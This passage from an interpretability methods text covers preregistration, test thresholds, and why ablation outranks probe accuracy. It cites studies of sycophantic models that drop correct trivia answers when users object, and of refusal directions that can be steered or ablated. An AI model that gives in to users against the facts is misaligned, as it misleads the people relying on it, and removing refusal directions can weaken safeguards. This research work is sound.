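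Phi-4 was the exception. Steering flipped only 8 of 190 errors, although the model determined the sign late at least as consistently as the others. In exploratory work on the discovery data, Agarwal and colleagues found that the wrong sign typically led by 17.8 logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens), at least twice the typical lead in the other models. The intervention removed only about half of this lead. Around 15 layers contributed to it, so changing two left most of the signal in place. At four times the standard dose, steering layer 37 alone flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors. The direction therefore affects which sign Phi-4 produces, but the standard dose was usually too weak to reverse it.

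The direction represents "minus" rather than "mistake". In Llama, the same intervention on determinants made 131 of 138 correct minus signs incorrect, but none of the 72 correct plus signs.

Of the 29 predictions, 23 passed, five were near-misses and one was a clear miss. The researchers withdrew a thirtieth, for Gemma, before measuring anything. The total is hard to interpret because the thresholds differ in difficulty. The threshold for determinant errors decided late was 40% for Mistral and 80% for Phi-4. Three of Phi-4's six passes were predictions that an intervention would do almost nothing. On the discovery data, steering had flipped 2 of Phi-4's 91 errors, so the researchers were not risking much if they ran that test before freezing the plan. The 23 passes also include Llama's steering test on determinants, which the researchers added later and labelled exploratory.

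Some of the scoring looks inconsistent. In both Gemma and Qwen, the activations for written minus and plus signs came out in the reverse of the predicted order at the main layers, but this is scored as a near-miss for Gemma and a miss for Qwen. The scorecard also lists Gemma's frozen layers as 55 and 58, with 58 and 60 chosen based on the held-out data, while other parts of the paper describe 58 and 60 as the frozen pair. If the scorecard is right, Gemma's flip rates in the table may contain some selection bias.

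The same experiment also shows why a plan should specify the denominator. For Mistral's determinant errors, the flip rate is 57.5% under the registered rule, which includes errors of either sign but divides only by the cases where the model initially preferred the written sign. The rate is 34% among all errors with a written minus.

### Keeping score

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models that learned to follow a girl's name with "she" and later in the same training run stopped doing so. They recorded each of their 42 registered predictions as passed (22), failed (12) or unscoreable (8).

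The researchers treated a prediction as unscoreable if the measuring instrument did not meet its own preconditions, or if an edit to the training data damaged unrelated abilities. This sometimes excluded predictions that had come true. In one condition, they replaced 64.5% of the pronouns supporting a rule with the opposite pronoun, and the rule disappeared in all three runs, as they had predicted. They voided the result because two of the runs also got worse at choosing between "a" and "an".

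They also registered seven results that would count against their main claims, and two of these occurred. In one, they tried to bring the rule back by adding supporting examples to the training data, at up to three times the density that sustains it in another data set, but no run passed the test for recovery. They had committed not to add random seeds after reading a verdict, and set aside 18 trained models, without evaluating them, for a later replication.

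Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, reports dozens of analyses of whether models compute intermediate values in arithmetic problems without writing them down. A table lists each analysis as pre-registered, pilot, exploratory or post hoc. For some of the post hoc analyses, Shalev Merin wrote down how to interpret the result before running the analysis.

The labels change how one reads the results. The first study looked for a sum in the model's activations and got a score of 0.118, below its registered threshold of 0.15. A second study passed on word problems, but with a threshold of 0.025 that Shalev Merin had set after seeing the first result. The table includes this detail and shows that the second study would not have passed the original threshold.

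### When the threshold is a bad one

A threshold fixed in advance can still be a poor test. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds for a complete explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets match. The explanation had to closely reproduce the network's outputs and weights, and to predict the effects of replacing and of removing individual components, with a correlation above 0.99 for each.

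The network met three of the thresholds, but it could hardly have failed them. McCann had built the explanation from the network's own weights, so the difference between their weights was zero. The original plan was to estimate the component effects quickly from gradients, but across five networks the correlation between these estimates and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann replaced this method with one that adds up gradients along a path between two activations. That sum mathematically equals the effect it is meant to predict, so the correlation rose above 0.999.

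The remaining threshold, on outputs, was a real test, and the network failed it with 1.74 times the permitted error. McCann points all this out and treats the three passes as checks on the software. The real test of the predictions about components was on four networks trained from other random seeds, where the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

A threshold can also be too strict to detect the effect it is meant to detect. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied a flaw in the data used to score explanations of network features. Chen pre-registered a test of whether the flaw changed the ranking of the features, and the test did not show that it had. When Chen then applied the decision rule to synthetic rankings, it first detected a problem when the flaw had a weight of 0.6 out of 1, and did so reliably only from 0.7. The test could therefore have missed a moderate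 distortion.

Before freezing the plan, the analyst can run such checks by planting an effect of known size in simulated data and by applying the test to cases where she already knows the answer. Shalev Merin did both. The first version of one test failed to detect a computed value even one token before the model wrote it down. Shalev Merin designed a new version and ran it on 420 synthetic data sets that contained no computed value. None scored above 0.19, and Shalev Merin then set the threshold at 0.30. The new version passed on two new cases with known answers before Shalev Merin applied it to the open questions.

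A researcher who discovers a problem with the registered rule only after the test should report the planned verdict and explain why it is weak. In one of Shalev Merin's experiments, the registered rule gave the verdict "not used" because replacing the component for a sum changed the answer less often than replacing the one for a difference. Later work showed that this comparison had little power. The effect was small but above zero when compared with that of a random component, and the paper now leaves open whether the component for the sum is used.

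### What a git commit can prove

Git computes the identifier of each saved version, or commit, from its contents and history, so nobody can alter an old plan without changing every later identifier. But the date on a commit comes from the author's computer, and she can set it to any day. She can also rewrite her repository's history or move a tag, a name attached to one commit. The date becomes convincing once somebody else holds a copy of the commit or a dated record of its identifier. Agarwal and colleagues report that they pushed each plan to their online repository before the held-out run. Chen plans to release the preregistrations only on publication, so readers cannot check them until then.

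An outside registry such as the Open Science Framework keeps a read-only copy of the analysis plan and dates it independently. Registrations there become public after an embargo of at most four years, which makes it harder to file several plans and reveal only the successful one.

Neither a commit nor a registry can show that the analyst hadn't already run the test. A clinical trial needs patients, approvals and months of work, which all leave records, but two hundred interchanges on a small model take minutes and may leave none. Agarwal and colleagues stored the held-out data with their plans, so the data already existed when they froze the plans. They had also already run the models on those problems to collect the errors, but they say they had not yet measured the activations or intervened on them. Their failures lend this some support, since anyone who had already tested Gemma would be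 unlikely to choose thresholds that it missed four times.

A more convincing approach is to create the test items after the plan is fixed. The analyst could register a program that writes prompts and specify that its seed will be a public random number that hasn't been generated yet. She may have already run thousands of prompts from the same program, but those runs just add to her discovery data. This doesn't work if there are only 60 usable subjects, because she could have tried them all. In that case, she could ask someone else to supply new subjects or apply the frozen plan to a model released later.

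### Exploration and confounding

A registered plan applies only to the test it describes, so researchers can still freely explore what they notice if they label the results as exploratory. The explanation of why Phi-4 resists steering, for example, came from unregistered work. An analyst with no reason to prefer one setting over another can also register all of them and report the spread of results, as Mahale did with the grid of circuit searches.

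An exploratory finding can become the next registered prediction. Li and Sreedhar registered two predictions from a theory of how much supporting evidence a rule needs to survive training, and both failed. Afterwards they noticed that a simpler way of counting the evidence fitted their results. They reserved this finding for a test on the models they had set aside, rather than claiming it as a success.

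Registration does not fix a confounded design. If every confident prompt is longer than its hesitant partner, the direction may encode prompt length instead of confidence, and the registered test will pass just as reliably. Li and Sreedhar faced this problem when they compared models trained on children's stories with models trained on web text. All four registered predictions held, but the two collections differ in many ways besides how often they support the pronoun rule. To isolate that factor, they used only the stories and edited the evidence for another rule, the choice between "a" and "an". As they converted more of the supporting examples into counterexamples, average accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.67, 0.49, 0.29, 0.13 and finally zero.

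### When the plan changes

Most plans need some changes. For each change, the analyst should report what the plan specified, what she did instead and why, and which results she had seen by then. She should also give the result under the original plan if she can still compute it. If she changes the plan before seeing any test results, the test remains valid. If she changes it afterwards, the planned analysis remains confirmatory and the revised analysis is exploratory.

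Some changes only correct a mistake. In one of Shalev Merin's studies, the frozen code required the model to answer 90% of the problems correctly, although the registered threshold was 50%. Shalev Merin corrected the threshold in the code after the first run, left the statistics unchanged and disclosed the error in the status table.

A plan can also leave a term undefined. Li and Sreedhar predicted that unrelated abilities would stay "within noise" without defining the phrase. They later set the tolerance at 0.05 and logged it before computing the verdicts.

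Other changes add a new test. After Li and Sreedhar failed to restore the pronoun rule, they suspected that about a third of the added examples came too late in training. They wrote a dated amendment before training any new models, then concentrated all the examples in the period before the rule usually disappears. None of the three runs recovered the rule. They kept the original failure in the ledger and added the new one.

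It helps to list every change in one place, as Aamir and Bin Adil did for their trivia experiment. McCann describes a change to the training method as the project's only deviation from its original proposal, but the same paper discloses that McCann also replaced the proposed gradient estimate and changed how the explanation was built. A reader who relied on the statement about a single deviation would miss the change that made two of the four thresholds impossible to fail.

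## Why ablation counts for more than probe accuracy, and where it misleads

Held-out families and a registered plan protect the analyst's result from circularity, but they don't ensure that it measures the right thing. Suppose her plan had specified the AUROC of her direction on 40 new subjects, and the result was a perfect 1.0. She would know that the direction separates confident prompts from hesitant ones, but not whether it has anything to do with the model's agreement.

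1. A probe's score depends only on the activations at one layer and their labels.
2. A claim of mediation is about what the later layers do with those activations.
3. Two networks can have identical activations at that layer but process them differently afterwards.

Suppose she edits the weights after layer 14 so that the coordinate along v no longer affects later layers. The activations at layer 14 don't change, so the AUROC is still 1.0. But an interchange there, which used to raise agreement by 12 points, now does nothing. The interchange therefore distinguishes the two networks, which no probe at layer 14 can do.

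Decoding is still useful for screening candidates, because a coordinate that has the same value in both versions of every prompt cannot mediate the effect of the wording.

### From reading a property to removing it

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's ability to learn. Their control tasks give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control, most of its accuracy could come from memorising words. Selectivity makes probe scores easier to interpret, but like accuracy, it depends only on activations and labels, so it cannot show whether the network uses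 the information.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and measuring how the model's predictions changed. To remove the property, they trained a probe, projected out its direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) summarise the main finding as being that how well a probe reads a property is not necessarily linked to how much the model's task depends on it.

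Tiwari and colleagues looked for the same gap inside a single probe. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely and used an existing truth probe at layer 20. A sparse autoencoder split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked these features once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing 16 of the shared features reversed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly only by alignment with the probe reversed 6%, although it shifted the probe's output more.

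The researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so the selection itself produced some of this difference. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. Removing random features reversed only 1% of answers, but most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given prompt, and removing an inactive feature has no effect.

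### Eight models that give in to users

Aamir and Bin Adil studied models that abandon correct trivia answers when a user objects. They evaluated directions of different quality, first with probes and then by ablation. They call a change from a correct answer to a wrong one a flip. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion.

They fitted the direction using only questions on which a model flipped under some objections and held its answer under others. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for holds from the average for flips, then averaged these differences over questions. Subtracting within each question removes most of what is specific to it. They left out one question at a time, fitted the direction on the rest, and scored the exchanges about the omitted question.

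Their registered gate required an AUROC of at least 0.70 that also exceeded the average of 20 runs with shuffled labels by more than two standard deviations. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to separate exchanges with an objection from those without one, and the AUROC was 1.000 in every model. The table gives the score at each model's best layer and the result of a separate search over all its attention heads.

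| Model | Questions used | Best layer: AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Best head: AUROC | Threshold for the best head | Heads above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0 |
| Qwen 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 3 |
| Qwen 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 12 |
| Qwen 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 4 |
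| Llama 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0 |
| Llama 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0 |
| Llama 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 6 |

Only the three largest models passed the gate. The head search looked for individual heads that carried a signal the residual stream did not show. The only candidate was Qwen 3B, by a margin of 0.006, and its three heads were scattered over layers 2, 29 and 35, which the researchers attribute to noise. The registered rule also required the best head to beat a threshold based on its own shuffled scores. Qwen 7B's best head failed this requirement, even though it had passed the stricter-sounding test across all heads, because extreme values in its shuffled scores inflated their standard deviation and raised the threshold to 0.924.

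The search also gave a reason to distrust high probe scores. Heads in layer 0 combine information about the input tokens only once, so they can hardly represent whether the model is about to give in. Yet 57% of Qwen 7B's layer-0 heads beat their own shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle third of layers. Each question appeared once with each type of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types of objection. A head could therefore score well by detecting the objection's wording.

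To check how much this mattered, Aamir and Bin Adil fitted a separate direction within each type of objection. All 46 cosine similarities between these directions were positive, though in Qwen 7B they ranged from only 0.10 to 0.50. So the main direction probably contains information beyond the type of objection, but this check can't show whether the model uses any of that information.

They next removed the direction at every layer and reran the exchanges on held-out questions. Because the ablation could also change a model's first answer, they counted only questions that the model initially got right both with and without the ablation.

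| Model | AUROC | Held-out questions | Flips without ablation | Change with ablation, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |

In Qwen 7B, the ablation prevented about a quarter of the flips. The share of replies that withdrew an answer without giving another fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the model did not merely become evasive. This is good evidence that removing the direction affects new questions, but weaker evidence that this particular direction matters, because the researchers did not ablate random directions in the same model. Their negative control was the direction that failed the gate in Qwen 1.5B, a different network.

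*From Behavior to Mechanism* compared ablating a fitted direction with ablating a random one in Llama-3.3-70B, which sometimes met a mildly objectionable request with a clarifying question instead of an answer. Ablating the fitted direction reduced such replies from 21 to 9 of 50 held-out items, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data swapped roles. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 such replies. The random ablation changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the replies, but barely changed how often the model asked a clarifying question.

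The same study shows that a probe's accuracy may reveal little about the model's own decision. The probe predicted the 70-billion-parameter model's behaviour with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had written none of the replies still reached 0.72, apparently because the prompts that drew a question were more ambiguous.

### Does a better probe predict a larger effect?

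Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's margin over the 0.70 gate predicts whether removing it will change behaviour, but three models are too few to establish this. Even if AUROC and effect were unrelated, the direction with the highest AUROC would have the largest effect one time in three. If the conclusion holds, an analyst could use a probe score, which takes little compute, to decide which directions are worth ablating.

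The order is also inconsistent. The direction that failed the gate, in Qwen 1.5B, reduced flips by 2.1 points, while the one that barely passed, in Llama 8B, increased them by 1.4. If the intervals are treated as roughly normal, the best direction, in Qwen 7B, reduced flips by 2.7 points more than the one that failed, but the 95% interval runs from about −2.7 to 8.1, so the data do not show that its effect was larger. The reduction was larger in Qwen 7B than in Llama 8B, by 6.2 points (1.3 to 11.1), but those two models also differ in family and training. The ablation software also made Llama 8B repeat itself in 13% of exchanges, with or without the ablation.

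Each AUROC is the highest of many layers, which can inflate it. If the layers' true AUROCs were similar, with a correlation of 0.9 between their estimates and 100 exchanges of each outcome, picking the best layer would add nearly 0.03, more than the 0.01 by which Llama 8B passed the gate. This selection doesn't bias the ablation results, which come from held-out questions, but it makes the gate margin an unreliable predictor.

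Qwen 14B would have been a useful fourth case. It passed with 0.720, and the registered plan required an ablation, but the researchers postponed the ablation because of a spending limit and predicted that it would have no effect.

### Directions that detect and steer but fail when removed

In April 2026 an independent researcher reported experiments on refusal and sycophancy that cast doubt on a simple link between probe quality and causal effect. For each model, the researcher fitted one direction by difference in means and another by logistic regression, then tested whether each could detect the behaviour, steer it, and reduce it when removed. According to the write-up, every direction had an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out data, and larger pushes produced steadily larger changes in behaviour, but removing a direction often did not reduce the behaviour.

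| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference in means | Removing the logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No clear effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

(The table in the write-up gives an AUROC of 0.49 for one of the Mistral directions, so the claim about detection has at least one exception.)

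A small example shows how a direction can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Let c be the coordinate that the model uses to decide whether to refuse, and let n be the formality of the prompt, which the model ignores when deciding. In the fitting prompts, the two classes differ by 1 in c and by 3 in n, so the difference in means is v = (1, 3)/√10. This direction detects refusal well, mostly through formality. It can also steer, since adding 10v raises c by 3.2. After ablation, however, the coordinate that matters is

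c′ = 0.9c − 0.3n.

On a prompt with c = 1 and n = 3, which matches the average difference in the fitting data, c′ is zero, so the ablation removes the signal completely. On an informal prompt with c = 1 and n = 0, 90% of the signal survives. The ablation can therefore succeed on held-out prompts that share the confound but fail on prompts that don't.

To fix this, the researcher removed the main axis of variation within the classes before computing the difference in means. In Gemma-2, this changed the effect of ablation from +3 points to −17. The researcher proposed using the original direction if its cosine similarity to the corrected one is at least 0.80, and the corrected direction otherwise. Across 22 combinations of model, behaviour and other settings, this rule identified all 17 directions for which ablation worked and flagged the other five.

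That perfect record is in-sample, because the researcher set the 0.80 threshold after seeing that the cosines in those same 22 cases left a gap between 0.55 and 0.92. Any threshold in the gap gives the same answers, but a new model could have a cosine inside the gap or break the pattern. The researcher expressed the least confidence that the threshold would transfer to other behaviours, but the individual ablations do not depend on it.

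### When the information survives the ablation

Other directions may carry the same information as v. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a network writes a binary value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first entry. Ablation leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The behaviour collapses if the later layers use the first entry and doesn't change if they use the second, even though y is still present in both cases.

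This is common in practice. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far. After removing a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations, and in 58 of 60 runs its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On two of the three tasks, removing a single direction reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%.

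Jiang then removed one direction after another until no linear probe beat chance, or until 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. On those two tasks, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, whereas removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%. In most of these cases, though, Jiang removed the directions at the last layer, where the network's answer is an almost linear function of the activations, so removing everything a linear probe can find there is almost certain to destroy the answer.

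Jiang concludes that single-direction ablation can't establish whether a model needs some information, however large or small the drop in performance. That is right for claims about information, but a mediation claim often concerns only one direction. If removing a direction v changes behaviour on new prompts far more than removing comparable directions, the model uses v, even if a second copy of the information exists. A null result is harder to interpret. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an ablation at layer 24 that left the target information almost fully decodable, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00, and classifies the lack of a behavioural effect as uninterpretable rather than negative.

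### Backups and self-repair

Even when an ablation removes something the model normally uses, other parts of the network may compensate. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer endings above 32. They removed the output of individual MLPs (the blocks in each layer that process each token position separately) and scored the preference as the average logit of the later endings minus the average logit of the earlier ones.

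| Removed | Fall in the score |
|---|---|
| MLP 1 | 0.374 |
| MLP 2 | 0.517 |
| Both | 1.107 |

The separate effects add up to 0.891, but removing both MLPs together has an effect 0.216 larger than that, because each partly compensates when only the other is removed.

Compensation can hide much larger effects than this. In the two-name completion task, one attention head copies the correct name to the output. When Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues inserted its normal output into a run on a sentence with different names, the correct name's lead rose by 2.575 logits, more than for any other head. Removing the same head from a normal run lowered the lead by only 0.294 logits, which ranks it twelfth, so an analyst who relied on ablation alone would underestimate its effect.

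Ablating more components can do less damage. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit for this task lowered the lead by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads help when the circuit is intact, but push the output toward the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

One remedy is to ablate suspected backups together with the main candidate. Another is to hold later components at their original values so that they cannot respond. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) tested the second remedy on the two-name task. In ordinary ablation, the backup heads appeared more important than the primary ones (0.74 against 0.14). Averaging over runs with various later components held fixed reversed the ranking, with 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups. But holding every eligible component fixed made the paper's circuit searches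 worse on GPT-2 and Llama, so this remedy does not always help.

For a direction, the analyst can do the interchange both ways to get a first indication of whether its effect depends on what else the wording changes. In the agreement example, v had an effect of 12 points under the hesitant wording and 15 under the confident wording. The 3-point difference is an interaction between v and whatever else the wording changes. If the two results were 12 and 1, she should look for a backup that is active under the confident wording.

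### Activations that no prompt produces

Setting z to zero can give the later layers an input they have never received. The usual remedy, replacing z with its average, can do the same. If z is close to 1 on every confident prompt and close to −1 on every hesitant one, no prompt produces the average value of 0.

An analyst should therefore check what else the ablation damages. Tiwari and colleagues confirmed that their model still answered every question with "True" or "False". In their circuit study, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues subtracted the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. With Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads found by one fast method damaged four of five target tasks about as much as removing those found by the best methods. But after the subtraction, the fast method's score was negative on three tasks, because removing its heads harmed other tasks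 more, on average, than the target task.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a case that is harder to detect, in which an interchange produces exactly the predicted answer along a direction the network does not use. Their toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x.

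In normal runs, only the third value carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is zero. Let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two. An interchange that moves z from an input of 5 into a run on 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The interchange has used variation in the first value to activate a normally dormant pathway through the second, which makes v look as though it carries the input to the output.

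Ablation gives the same false impression. Removing v from the run on input 1 gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to zero. New data do not help, because the same algebra holds for every pair of inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 on the two-name task, in an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. They argue that MLPs are especially prone to this because their hidden layer has many more dimensions than their output, so a large part of the hidden activation has no effect. They consider the residual stream less risky, and found a direction there that held up under further tests. As a diagnostic, they split v into a part that affects the output of the next weights and a part that doesn't, then repeated the interchange along the first part alone. If the effect mostly disappears, they suspect an illusion.

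Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this diagnostic can reject a correct direction. In the toy network, the correct direction, (0, 0, 1), retains only 20% of its effect while the misleading direction retains 40%, so the diagnostic favours the wrong one. If the analyst rescales the retained part to length one, both directions keep their full effect and the diagnostic cannot distinguish them.

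Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Interchanges in MLPs produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although the model solves 91.6% of the original sentences. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They reject the word "illusion" and describe such cases as ordinary facts about how networks represent information.

The reply is convincing about the diagnostic and about how weak the GPT-2 result was, but the underlying problem remains because the toy interchange still succeeds through a pathway that normal runs never use. We can see this by holding the suspected dormant value, the second hidden value, at its usual level of zero. An interchange along the misleading v then leaves the output at 1, while an interchange along (0, 0, 1) still changes it to 5.

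A difference in means is also less vulnerable than a direction optimised to change the output. A dormant value has the same average in both classes, so it cancels out of the difference, apart from sampling noise. In the toy network, the difference in means points along (1, 0, 1), and the interchange gives exactly the donor's activation, (5, 0, 5). *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses a similar defence by searching for subspaces that share little information with each other, instead of those with the largest effect when patched.

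### What a null ablation refutes

Suppose the analyst ablates her direction v on held-out families and agreement changes by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 3. This is strong evidence against the claim that removing v at those layers changes average agreement on such prompts by 5 points or more when the rest of the network runs normally on the altered activations. She should withdraw any claim that v is necessary for the model's agreement.

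Despite this result, the model may still use the speaker's confidence, because it may also represent that confidence along other directions. The direction v may also have a role in normal runs, since a backup may have taken over when v was ablated. An average effect of zero can hide increases in some families and decreases in others. If she measures only whether the final answer changes, she may miss a real effect that is too small to change it, as with Phi-4's resistance to steering.

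She can make a null result more informative by replacing the whole activation to check that the layer and token position matter at all, refitting the probe after the ablation, and ablating any likely backups at the same time. If replacing the whole activation has a large effect, no probe recovers the information after the ablation, and agreement still doesn't change, then neither v nor any linear copy of it at that position is likely to carry the effect. Even then, v may be a perfectly good detector, which is enough for a company that only wants to know when users sound confident.

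### Ranking the evidence

For a mediation claim, the usual kinds of evidence rank as follows, starting with the strongest.

1. An interchange or ablation on held-out families that has a larger effect than the same intervention along matched random directions and leaves unrelated abilities intact. The random directions should carry about as much variance as v, because an arbitrary direction in 4,096 dimensions contains so little of the activation that removing it rarely does anything. Interchange is preferable where matched pairs exist, since it uses values of z that real prompts produce.
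2. Steering on held-out families, with the same controls. It shows that the later layers respond to v, but the push may be larger than any natural difference, and the model may never use that response on ordinary prompts.
3. Decoding on held-out families. It shows that the activations contain something that predicts the label on new items. The directions of Shih and colleagues for facts about states and countries decoded authority almost perfectly, yet single-layer interchange had effects of at most 0.038.
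4. Decoding on the data used to fit the direction. With 100 prompts per class, pure noise can give an AUROC of 1.0, so this is hardly evidence at all.

An ablation is not the strongest evidence merely because it is an intervention. If the analyst optimised the direction to change the answers on a set of prompts, the ablation's effect on those prompts may be entirely circular, and a good held-out probe would tell her more about new prompts. Precision also matters, so a steering experiment with a clear effect across 40 families can be more informative than a five-family ablation whose interval runs from −20 to 15 points.

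By these standards, the ablation in Qwen 7B is good evidence, but it still needs a comparison with random directions from the same model. The ablation in *From Behavior to Mechanism* is stronger evidence because its effect was larger and appeared in both halves of the data, but the comparison used only one random direction per split, and those directions were not matched for variance. Neither study reports how the ablation affected unrelated abilities.
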